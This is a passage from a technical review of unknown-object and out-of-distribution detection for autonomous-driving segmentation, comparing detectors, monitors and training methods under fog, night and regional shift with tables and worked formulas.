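Adaptation also takes time. On a graphics card that was already old in 2023, one image took 2.7 seconds with ATTA and 1.2 seconds without it, and peak memory use nearly tripled. Estimating $p$ accounted for most of the extra time. Since fog rarely changes from one frame to the next, a car could reuse the estimate, which would reduce the total to 1.5 seconds. Reusing the retrained layers is riskier. On RoadAnomaly, whose images are unrelated, this raised FPR95 to between 51% and 68%, depending on their order. Reusing the layers might work better on consecutive video frames.

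Later adaptation methods face the same conflict between improving recognition of known classes and keeping unknown ones distinct. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) addresses this conflict, but its method improved mIoU by only about 0.25 percentage points on real street scenes in rain and snow. The alternative is to train for both kinds of shift before the car goes on the road.

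### False alarms on Indian roads

Artificial fog changes only the look of a scene, while a new country changes the road surface, traffic and street layout all at once. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested 13 detectors on video from India after training on German streets. They observed many false positives from all the detectors, and more at night. They judged this by looking at example frames, and based the claim about night on a single picture.

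Their measurements allow a rough check, because they ran the same detectors on two German datasets, SOS and Lost and Found. The table shows six of the 13 detectors. Each cell gives FPR95, then AP, both in per cent. The last row gives the AP of random guessing, which equals the share of obstacle pixels.

| Detector | SOS (Germany) | Lost and Found (Germany) | LidarSOD (India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 20.1 / 72.2 | 56.1 / 7.3 | 27.1 / 1.8 |
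| Energy | 24.7 / 65.9 | 78.7 / 6.2 | 75.2 / 1.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 25.1 / 64.8 | 22.8 / 15.0 | 46.4 / 2.6 |
| RbA | 7.7 / 86.2 | 94.4 / 43.0 | 86.4 / 2.1 |
| M2F-Video | 15.6 / 57.2 | 27.3 / 60.5 | 54.1 / 1.1 |
| CC-SAM2 | 3.7 / 79.2 | 6.2 / 57.8 | 25.6 / 14.0 |
| Random guessing (AP only) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The FPR95 results are mixed. Values for the Indian frames are mostly higher than for SOS, but lower than for Lost and Found with nine of the 13 detectors. AP, which falls when detectors rank normal pixels above real obstacles, matches what Rai and colleagues saw much more closely. It was lower in India than on either German set for 12 of the 13 detectors. Obstacles are about half as common in the Indian frames as in Lost and Found, but that difference is too small to explain a fall in AP from 60.5% to 1.1%.

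The datasets differ in camera, resolution and obstacles as well as place. Some of the false positives may be correct detections. For example, an auto-rickshaw has no class of its own in Cityscapes, so a detector would be right to flag one, but a test that labels only road obstacles would count it as a false positive.

The detector that performed best in India was CC-SAM2, one of Rai and colleagues' own. It builds on SAM 2, a foundation model for outlining objects in video, and uses two consecutive frames at a time. Its FPR95 was still about four times as high in India as on Lost and Found.

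### What has improved since 2023

Newer detectors cope much better with changed scenes than PEBAL, so its failure in fog is now mostly of historical interest. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 1,200 driving scenes with unknown objects in clear weather, cloud, rain, fog and snow and at night, and tested RPL, Mask2Anomaly, RbA and UNO on them. On average, FPR95 was 7.8% in clear weather and 11.0% in adverse conditions. The biggest losses were in tunnels and at night, where AP fell by 3 to 5 points. An image model generated the scenes, and people kept only those with clear annotations, which may have excluded the thickest fog.

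*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) reports similar false-positive rates in another test on road scenes in adverse conditions. The rate was 9.6% for RbA and 6.8% for the paper's own method, which uses a diffusion model.

Part of the improvement comes from the underlying networks. The detectors in the 2023 fog test used convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Most transformers normalise each input by its own statistics, so they don't rely on recorded averages that may not fit new conditions. When Gao and colleagues computed the plain energy score with a transformer called Segmenter, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 19.8%, compared with 70.2% for their convolutional network. That gain is far larger than ATTA's, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

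Mask2Anomaly and RbA also switched to networks that propose whole regions and assign each a class. A pixel counts as unknown if it belongs to no region of a known class. A patch of odd-looking asphalt is therefore not flagged if it belongs to a large region that the network classifies as road.

The most recent idea is to use language. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, argue that detectors trained only on images flag clouds and trees because they react to unusual texture and colour. Their detector uses CLIP to compare image features with the names of the known classes, so that an unusual cloud can still match "sky". For each class $k$, it combines the network's confidence with a text similarity for the pixel and another for the whole image:

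$$S = 1 - \max_k\left(0.7\,S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)} + 0.2\,S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\,S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\right)$$

Suppose a cloud and a crate both get a network confidence of 0.5 and a whole-image similarity of 0.3 for their best class, so confidence alone cannot separate them. If the text similarity is 0.9 for the cloud and 0.2 for the crate, the cloud scores 0.44 and the crate 0.58.

This detector is based on Mask2Anomaly. Its FPR95 was much lower than Mask2Anomaly's on RoadAnomaly21 (3.5% versus 14.6%), but only slightly lower on the older RoadAnomaly (12.9% versus 13.2%). On Lost and Found, its FPR95 was higher (8.4% versus 4.4%), although its AP was better (69.5% versus 46.0%).

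*Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) found a similar split. Its method trains with words at various distances in meaning from the known classes, so the detector learns a range of possible unknowns. FPR95 was 8.0% on RoadAnomaly but 15.0% on Lost and Found, where Mask2Anomaly had 4.4%. Language seems to help most with large objects in varied scenes. Lost and Found has small obstacles on familiar-looking streets, and CLIP, which was trained on captions of whole pictures, may provide little information about a small box in the distance.

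Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP to filter out false alarms. Their method finds gaps in the area the network labels as road, cuts out each gap and compares it with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If a class matches with confidence above 0.8, the method dismisses the alarm. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, which include night and bad weather, the filter reduced FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% recall) from 2.84% to 0.41%, but on RoadAnomaly it stayed at 28.9%.

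In *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) present a method that also names each unknown region. They argue that false positives then matter less, because a wrongly flagged region still gets a meaningful label. The label "puddle" does give a planner more information than "unknown", but the planner can use it only if its designers have decided what the car should do about puddles.

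RoadAnomaly allows a comparison across these years, since nearly every paper uses it:

| Detector | Year | Uses language | FPR95 on RoadAnomaly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | no | 44.6 |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 2023 | no | 33.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | no | 13.2 |
| RbA, trained with pasted objects | 2023 | no | 6.9 |
| UNO | 2024 | no | 9.2 |
| Song and Lee | 2025 | yes | 8.0 |
| Reichard and colleagues | 2025 | yes | 14.9 |
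| He and colleagues | 2026 | yes | 12.9 |
| Yan and Elger | 2026 | yes | 28.9 |

Most of the progress had come by the end of 2023, from detectors that judge whole regions without using language. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some detectors trained with pasted-in objects, while others, such as Yan and Elger's, need no retraining. RoadAnomaly is also small and mixes differences in weather, place and camera, so its scores can't show how much worse a given detector would perform in fog.

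Many published scores also cover only part of each image. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) note that the standard scoring for Lost and Found ignores everything outside the road and pavement. They tested PixOOD, a leading detector on that set, which compares image patches with typical patches of each known class. Its features come from the foundation model DINOv2, and their faster version runs at 75 frames per second on a computer small enough for a car. With the standard scoring, FPR95 was 1.81% and AP was 87.46%. Over the full frame, FPR95 was 70.49% and AP was 0.20%, hardly better than the 0.12% or so expected by chance, which is the share of the image that obstacles fill.

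These were clear-weather images from the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so a detector can flag most of a frame even without a change in conditions. A car could ignore alarms outside the road if it knew where the road was. Human annotators outline the road for the benchmark, but a car has to rely on its own perception network, which may lose the outline in the same fog that causes the false alarms.

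## Does training for new conditions hide unknown objects?

Training for new conditions can hide unknown objects. Domain generalisation trains a network to assign the usual labels confidently when a scene looks unfamiliar, and the network may then be just as confident about an object it has no class for. Training a network to detect unknown objects can have the opposite side effect and lower its confidence about ordinary cars and roads in bad weather. Neither side effect is inevitable, but both occur often enough that researchers now test for them together.

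Researchers in this field usually hold that a good system should tolerate covariate shift and flag only semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which compares about 40 detectors for image classifiers, gives two reasons. First, a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. Second, a system usually discards the predictions it flags, so flagging blurry dogs would throw away correct answers.

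### Counting shifted objects as normal

Older benchmarks took their normal images from the training dataset and their unknown objects from other datasets. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* added known objects from other sources to the normal group. In one test, a network learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the detector had to flag letters and pictures of clothing. When only MNIST digits counted as normal, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 88.8% for letters and 99.4% for clothing. When house numbers and postal digits also counted as normal, these fell to 32.5% and 39.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. About 78% of the normal images came from the new sources, so the detector was mostly rating photographed house numbers as more novel than letters.

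The same paper found that a detector could do very well on the old test without using shapes at all. The detector's score used only the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer features, which reflect contrast and texture much more than content. This style score had an AUROC of 99.8% for letters.

The paper's own detector, SEM, removes the style score from an overall score. If $p(x)$ is the density of the network's final features and $p(x_n)$ the density of the style features, then

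$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

and a low value indicates novelty. Suppose a blurry dog and an unknown object both have $\log p(x) = -20$. The dog's style is rare, with $\log p(x_n) = -15$, so its SEM score is −5. The unknown object has a common style, with $\log p(x_n) = -4$, so it scores −16 and the detector flags it. SEM had an AUROC of 96.7% for letters with the shifted digits included. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it was only about 4 points better than softmax confidence (75.7% versus 71.6% for the harder unknown objects), so subtracting style works much less well once images get complicated.

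Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the thousand classes of ImageNet. They added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the normal group. On the harder unknown objects, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC. The AUROC of softmax confidence, for example, fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a method that sorts classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. But the classifier's accuracy also dropped, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so some of the false alarms were on pictures that the classifier got wrong, and it isn't obvious that a monitor should pass them.

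### Training for one shift at a time

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for driving. It compares Cityscapes-trained networks on two test sets that label both known classes and unknown objects. The first, ACDC-POC, has 200 bad-weather and night scenes from ACDC, with unknown objects added by an image generator. The second has 240 scenes from MUAD.

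All networks in the table have the same convolutional architecture. Both measures are percentages, and FPR95 is the share of known pixels that raise false alarms.

| Training | Aimed at | ACDC-POC FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | neither | 55.50 | 46.89 | 72.78 | 29.47 |
| Rule-based augmentation | new conditions | 72.79 | 48.60 | 81.08 | 29.42 |
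| RobustNet | new conditions | 62.65 | 47.41 | 58.64 | 32.18 |
| PEBAL | unknown objects | 14.35 | 45.59 | 47.56 | 29.08 |
| RPL | mainly unknown objects | 1.20 | 46.35 | 24.45 | 29.86 |
| Pasted objects and rule-based augmentation | both | 1.30 | 46.76 | 20.37 | 27.83 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | both | 1.01 | 54.12 | 18.74 | 31.33 |

Rule-based augmentation randomly changes the colour, contrast, sharpness and framing of the training images. On ACDC-POC it raised mIoU by 1.7 points, but false alarms rose by 17 points. The earlier deer example, with logits (−4, 4, −3), shows how this can happen. If training on altered images made the network more confident about anything car-like, the deer's logits might rise to (0, 8, 1). Its energy would then fall from −4.0 to −8.0, below the threshold of −7, and the detector would pass the deer as a car.

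PEBAL shows the opposite side effect on the same images. It reduced false alarms from 55.5% to 14.4% but lowered mIoU by 1.3 points.

RobustNet, which suppresses the parts of the features that carry an image's style, is a clear counterexample because it improved both segmentation and detection of unknown objects on MUAD. RPL, which trains a small extra block to react to pasted objects, also improved both on MUAD, and on ACDC-POC it greatly reduced false alarms while lowering mIoU by only half a point. Rule-based augmentation made detection worse on MUAD and left segmentation unchanged. Whether the two goals conflict, and how much, seems to depend heavily on the training method.

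### Where the conflict comes from

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a version of the trade-off for classifiers that use softmax confidence. Detection training often shows the network foreign pictures and penalises it for any answer other than equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. This penalty, $L_{\text{det}}$, cannot fall below $\log K$, which it reaches when the probabilities are exactly equal. The theorem gives a lower limit for the error on known objects under covariate shift:

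$$\text{error} \geq C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{det}} - \log K\right]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how differently a network of the given type can treat shifted known objects and unknown ones. As detection training succeeds, $L_{\text{det}}$ approaches $\log K$, so the middle term vanishes and the lower limit rises to $C - 2d$. If $d$ is small, a network that is unsure about unknown objects must also be unsure about shifted known ones. If $d$ is large, the limit is too low to matter, so the theorem doesn't show that the trade-off is universal. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is usually limited in practice because unknown objects are so diverse that some will resemble known ones.

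Their experiments used small photographs, with added noise as the covariate shift, and measured misses by FPR95. A detector called POEM reduced misses from 42.0% to 3.3%, but accuracy on noisy pictures fell from 87.4% to 78.9%. For an energy-based detector, the weakest setting of detection training reduced misses from 20.6% to 14.7% without lowering accuracy. The strongest setting reduced them to 6.1%, but the error on noisy pictures rose from 9.6% to 24.4%. With larger photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, no method lost more than about 1.5 points of accuracy, but detection also improved much less.

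Their remedy separates doubt about the class from doubt about whether the input is familiar. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of class probabilities is, rather than a single set. The parameters (80, 10, 10) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both give the first class an average probability of 80%, but the second distribution is far more spread out, as if based on much less evidence. Training spreads out the distribution for foreign pictures while keeping the average probabilities the same. This gave 5.9% misses and 88.0% accuracy on noisy pictures, slightly better than without detection training.

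Generalisation training can also help detection directly. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training picture, raised the classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. It also raised the AUROC of one of the best detectors, ASH, from 78.2% to 82.2% on the harder unknown objects. The suggested explanation is that varied training pictures push the network towards features that belong to the class, such as the shape of an ear, and away from incidental textures that an unknown object might share. However, another augmentation, which changes artistic style, slightly lowered both accuracy and the AUROC of softmax confidence.

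### Training on both shifts at once

Gao and colleagues noticed that augmentation mostly changes whole images, whereas training for unknown objects changes single objects. A network trained with both can therefore learn the shortcut of treating any strange-looking object as unknown. It then flags a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unusual clothes. Their method breaks this shortcut with new training images, a separate novelty score and a new loss.

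Each image starts as the label map of a Cityscapes street, with the outline of an object that Cityscapes has no class for pasted in. ControlNet, an add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion, then draws the whole scene from this map. A text prompt specifies one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night. It also names the object and describes it as "accidentally staying on the road". Because the generator draws the object and the street together, they share the same light and texture, and the network can't learn to detect the object from pasted edges. The generator also changes how the cars and people look, so the images include unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes.

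The generator sometimes leaves out the object or draws a familiar one, so an automatic filter discards such images. During training, the segmentation loss also excludes the 20% of generated pixels where the network's prediction differs most from the label, since many of these are drawing errors.

The novelty score is an energy score with its own weights. An ordinary energy score uses the same logits that decide the class, so changing one changes the other. Gao and colleagues copy the final layer's weights and train the copy, $W^o$, only for novelty. If $f(x)$ is a pixel's feature vector, and the sign is set so that high values indicate novelty, the score is

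$$u(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f(x)\,W^o_c}$$

The loss compares scores in pairs. With $u_{\text{unk}}$ for an unknown pixel, $u_{\text{orig}}$ for a known pixel in an original image and $u_{\text{shift}}$ for a known pixel in a generated one, the penalty for each set of three is

$$\max(0, \lambda_1 - (u_{\text{unk}} - u_{\text{orig}})) + \max(0, \lambda_2 - (u_{\text{unk}} - u_{\text{shift}})) + \max(0, \lambda_3 + u_{\text{shift}} - u_{\text{orig}})$$

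The margins $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 10, 5 and 5. In the earlier example, dry road had an energy of −9.0, foggy road −4.2 and the deer −4.0. Suppose training changes these energies to −9, −8 and 1.

| Aim | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Deer at least 10 above dry road | 5.0 | 0 |
| Deer at least 5 above foggy road | 4.8 | 0 |
| Foggy road close to dry road | 9.8 | 6.0 |
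| Total | 19.6 | 6.0 |

With the old threshold of −7, the monitor now accepts both roads and flags the deer. The last penalty is still 6 because the formula, taken literally, reaches zero only when foggy road scores 5 lower than dry road. Gao and colleagues say they want the scores to be similar, so the published formula is stricter than their description.

Training has two stages. The first changes only $W^o$, and this alone roughly doubled the baseline's performance on the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images. The second also adjusts the network's features, using the pairwise loss and the ordinary segmentation loss.

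### What the method gained

On ACDC-POC, the trained network had an AP of 82.4%, an FPR95 of 1.0% and an mIoU of 54.1%. RPL was close on detection, with an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 1.2%, so the main improvement over RPL was 8 points of mIoU. Much of this came from night scenes, where mIoU rose from 24.4% with RPL to 35.4%. In fog, mIoU was slightly lower than with RPL, at 69.1% compared with 71.2%. On MUAD, the method was the best at detection, but RobustNet's mIoU was 0.9 points higher.

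Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | ACDC-POC FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.01 | 54.12 | 18.74 | 31.33 |
| Ordinary energy score instead of separate weights | 2.00 | 53.43 | 25.73 | 31.67 |
| Fixed target scores instead of pairwise differences | 1.60 | 53.22 | 24.58 | 32.68 |
| No removal of badly drawn pixels | 1.27 | 54.26 | 22.57 | 31.73 |

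They conclude that every part helps with both tasks, but the table supports this only for detection. All reduced versions had slightly higher mIoU on MUAD than the full method, and on ACDC-POC they were within a point of it. The better segmentation in new conditions therefore probably comes from the generated images, and the new score and loss mainly keep detection from getting worse.

The generated images can make detection worse without the new loss. When Gao and colleagues trained RPL on them using its original method, FPR95 on ten validation images from SegmentMeIfYouCan rose from 7.2% to 23.9%. With their own training method, it was 3.9%. Generating both shifts in a single step had a smaller effect, lowering FPR95 on RoadAnomaly to 7.5%, compared with 9.3% when each generated image had only one kind of shift.

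Some of the trade-off remains with the method. Multiplying all three margins by 10 lowered FPR95 on the same ten images from 3.9% to 2.2%, but mIoU on MUAD fell from 31.3% to 29.6%, about the level of ordinary training. Dividing the margins by 10 raised FPR95 to 5.2% and mIoU to 32.5%. Gao and colleagues consider these effects minor. They are small compared with the overall improvement, but they go in the direction expected from the trade-off.

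### How well the results carry over to real roads

An FPR95 of 1% is too optimistic for a real car. The unknown objects in ACDC-POC are inpainted, so they may contain traces of the generator that a detector could recognize, and a method trained on generated objects could have an advantage. But RPL, which was trained on pasted photographs, did nearly as well, which suggests that the objects are simply easy to find. On RoadAnomaly, whose objects are real, the same kind of network falsely flagged 16.1% of normal pixels, only slightly fewer than RPL's 17.7%. A version built on Mask2Former, a transformer network that labels whole regions, reduced this to 7.5%.

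MUAD is entirely synthetic, and networks trained on real streets reach only around 30% mIoU on it, whatever the method. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in real weather.

The generator also draws distant scenes, small objects and anything containing text poorly. On ACDC-POC, the method raised accuracy for pavements by 20 points compared with ordinary training, but accuracy for traffic signs and poles hardly changed, and vegetation got 3 points worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor generated images of these classes. The weakness with small objects is more worrying for a monitor, which needs to find things like a lost exhaust pipe 80 metres ahead. More images may not solve this, since the benefit levelled off as the generated set grew to three times the size of Cityscapes.

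Later work has improved on the detection results but has seldom repeated the joint test. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) avoids the conflict by freezing the segmentation network and training a separate branch for unknown objects. Detection training therefore can't worsen the segmentation of known classes, but it can't improve it in bad weather either. In comparisons that cover only detection, LARAD's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly is 4.0%, compared with 7.5% for Gao and colleagues' method, which has the higher AP on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles (95.3% versus 90.6%).

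Liu and colleagues also trained four detectors on their generated ClimaOoD scenes, which raised AP by an average of 3.25 points. This supports the idea behind the training images, but they didn't measure mIoU. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses a subset of MUAD deliberately chosen for its less extreme weather and light. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, change the goal by training networks to name unseen classes, such as cones and barriers, in unseen places and weather. If that worked reliably, many objects that are now unknown would get a correct label and need no alarm.

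### Does tolerance hide real failures?

However, covariate shift often makes the network perform worse. Wang and colleagues give the example of night, when a system may know every class in the scene and still perform badly. A monitor trained to tolerate darkness would then give no warning.

Gao and colleagues' results show that this is a real risk. Over all of ACDC-POC, their detector flags about 1% of known pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown ones. But the network mislabels, on average, 15% of each known class's pixels, and 35% at night, so many wrong labels must pass without an alarm. The loss makes this more likely because it lowers the novelty score of every known pixel in a generated image, even when the network labels it wrongly, such as by mistaking a car in the dark for a wall.

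The usual reply is that poor performance at night needs a different warning, because if darkness sets off the unknown-object alarm across the whole frame, the planner can no longer use that alarm to locate a deer. Wang and colleagues therefore describe two detectors, one for new categories and one for changed conditions.

This reply is convincing only for a car that has the second detector. In a car with a single monitor, tolerance training removes a crude warning of bad conditions without replacing it. A partial remedy would be to lower the novelty score only where the network's label is correct, so that the car mislabeled in the dark could still raise an alarm. But the score would then partly measure likely error instead of the kind of shift, so an alarm would no longer necessarily mean that the object is unknown.

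## Do whole-image monitors notice the hazard or the scenery?

An unknown-object detector that tolerates bad conditions doesn't warn about them, but a whole-image monitor could. Some researchers want the same monitor to flag unknown objects too, and in published tests it does very well at both. But many of these tests compare hazard frames from one set of streets with normal frames from another, so a monitor can get a high score by reacting to the streets, even if the hazard has no effect.

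### The case for flagging every departure from the training data

Keser and colleagues want one monitor to flag new objects, new conditions and any mixture of the two, mainly because nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet. Detectors trained on pasted objects or artificial fog may fail on other kinds of shift. A monitor that models only normal data needs no examples of shift and no access to the perception network's internal layers.

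Keser and colleagues add two arguments against relying on unknown-object detectors alone. A frame has about two million pixels, so even an error rate of one in a million pixels would produce about two false alarms per frame. These detectors also get worse in unfamiliar conditions, so the car needs another component to decide when to trust them. Keser and colleagues also believe that a frame with one detected shift very probably contains others, so the car should reprocess the whole image, but they give no measurements to support this.

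This position conflicts with the common view that a system should tolerate covariate shift. A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar will also flag a lot of harmless novelty. It also makes some assumptions about what it will encounter, since the longer version of the paper sets the alarm threshold using normal samples and a few novel ones.

### How the monitor works

A pretrained vision model extracts features from the perception network's training images (the Cityscapes training set), and the monitor fits a density model to those features. The monitor raises an alarm when the density of a new frame's features is too low. The vision model needs no further training.

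Keser and colleagues compared 19 versions of four vision models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text. The best overall combination was Grounding DINO with a normalising flow. It uses features from the last three layers of the image encoder, a Swin transformer, which merges small image regions into larger ones.

The flow transforms the training vectors until they resemble a standard bell curve. Each layer splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changes only the second:

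$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The first half stays unchanged, so the step is easy to reverse, and reordering the features between layers gives every feature a turn. For one layer, the log-density of a frame is

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(y \mid 0, I) + \sum_i s(x_1)_i$$

The last term corrects for stretching. Suppose $x_1$ is a frame's brightness and $x_2$ its amount of texture, both measured relative to the average. In the training images, $x_2$ is usually close to $2x_1$, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow could learn $s = \log 2$ and $t = -4x_1$, so that $y_2 = 2(x_2 - 2x_1)$. A bright frame with the usual texture, (1, 2), then gets a log-density of −1.6. A foggy frame at (1, 0) gets −9.6, although neither its brightness nor its texture is unusual alone.

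### Results with Grounding DINO

In the table, FPR95 measures misses. For the ACDC rows, the monitor was trained on ACDC's clear-weather images instead of Cityscapes, and other clear-weather ACDC images were the normal group.

| Test images | What changes | AUROC | FPR95 (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Small real obstacles | 0.95 | 16% |
| Bravo-Synobj | Objects that an image generator adds to Cityscapes images | 0.99 | 2% |
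| Foggy Cityscapes, thin | Synthetic fog | 0.86 | 36% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | Synthetic fog | 1.00 | 0% |
| Bravo-Synflare | Synthetic lens flare | 0.99 | 5% |
| ACDC fog | Real fog | 0.98 | 8% |
| ACDC night | Darkness | 0.99 | 2% |
| ACDC snow | Real snow | 0.99 | 4% |
| ACDC rain | Real rain | 0.89 | 35% |

The monitor did worst on real rain and thin synthetic fog, missing more than a third of the frames. On synthetic rain, which puts drops on the lens, it missed at most 2%. The real rain images, from ACDC, mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Keser and colleagues take the difference between the two kinds of rain as a sign that such monitors respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene.

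CLIP with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training features, does better on wet roads. It missed 14% of the rain frames, but it also missed 79% of the frames in thin fog. The results for Grounding DINO are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 95 combinations (19 encoders, each with five density models) after seeing how all of them did on these test sets.

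The same study compared the monitor with scores from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. These are the AUROC values:

| Score | Lost and Found | Bravo-Synobj | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, with flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
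| Grounding DINO, with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Energy is useful for single pixels but no better than guessing for whole frames. GradNorm, which scores a frame by the gradients it produces in the network, detects fog and rain almost perfectly but does worse than guessing on the synthetic objects. Keser and colleagues suggest that GradNorm responds to changes across the whole image and that an added object changes the gradients too little. If so, GradNorm's 0.80 on Lost and Found is hard to explain, because the obstacles there are tiny.

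### Does filtering out unfamiliar images help?

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the monitor finds images that the perception network gets wrong. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, then ranked the images by familiarity and removed the least familiar. The table gives mIoU in per cent on the remaining images.

| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
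|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three networks improved at every step, so the novelty score does carry information about errors. But ResNet-50's gain of 5.8 points required discarding three quarters of the images. The experiment also assumes that a perfectly reliable backup driver takes over for each discarded image.

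The ranking compares Indian images only with one another, which a monitor in a car would not do. With the threshold set to pass 95% of Cityscapes frames, the same monitor flagged practically every Indian image, including the most familiar quarter.

### A monitor built from the perception network's own features

Schmidt and colleagues, who assign changed conditions to a whole-image monitor and new objects to a pixel-level one, tested a cheaper design. It takes the features from the encoder of U3HS, a convolutional segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and averages them over all positions in the frame. One version fits a mixture of bell curves to the resulting vectors. Another uses the distance from the frame's vector $f$ to its 50th-nearest neighbour in the training set, $f_{(50)}$:

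$$s(x) = -\lVert f - f_{(50)} \rVert^2$$

A low score means that few training images lie nearby. The researchers compared both versions with a simple baseline, the average uncertainty over all pixels, computed for U3HS and for Prior2Former, a transformer network. The table gives AUROC, with Cityscapes as the normal group.

| Test images | Bell curves | 50th neighbour | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
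|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A2D2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| ACDC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The A2D2 images come from German roads, like those in Cityscapes, but Audi recorded them with a different camera. Schmidt and colleagues chose A2D2 as a minor shift and India as a major one, yet the monitor separated both from Cityscapes almost perfectly. A carmaker that changed its camera could therefore get constant alarms on ordinary German streets, even if the perception network had no trouble there.

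Foggy Cityscapes, which keeps the original streets and camera, was the hardest set to detect. Rainy Cityscapes was also slightly harder than the sets from elsewhere, which Schmidt and colleagues suggest is likely due to differences between camera sensors. The near-perfect AUROC on ACDC is weak evidence that the monitor detects bad weather, because those images also differ from Cityscapes in place and camera. The ACDC tests by Keser and colleagues are more informative because they compare bad weather with clear weather from the same dataset.

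### Why average uncertainty fails

Average uncertainty did worse than guessing in seven of the ten tests. On Indian images, U3HS had an AUROC of 0.10, so its average uncertainty was usually lower for these images than for the German street images it had trained on. Schmidt and colleagues blame poor calibration and the averaging, which discards the pattern of uncertainty within the frame.

Averaging can reverse the ranking. Suppose pixels at object edges have an uncertainty of 0.5 and all others 0.1. A busy familiar street with 20% edge pixels then averages 0.18, and an empty foreign road with 10% averages 0.14. An unknown obstacle that fills 0.11% of the foreign frame and has an uncertainty of 0.9 adds only about 0.001. The foreign road therefore scores as more normal than the familiar street, even though only the foreign road has an obstacle.

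### Thin fog and dense fog

A missed shift matters less if it does no harm. To examine this, Schmidt and colleagues compared detection with segmentation accuracy at three densities of synthetic fog:

| Fog density | AUROC of the monitor | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Dense fog is easy to detect and reduces accuracy more than thin fog, which is hard to detect and reduces it little. The correlation between AUROC and mIoU is −0.93 for Prior2Former and −0.96 for U3HS, but each figure is based on only three points, and three random numbers would fall into the expected order one time in six. The relationship is also partly inevitable, since denser fog changes the image more and hides more of the scene. It would be more useful to know whether the score predicts errors across different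 kinds of shift, and the A2D2 result gives reason to doubt that it does.

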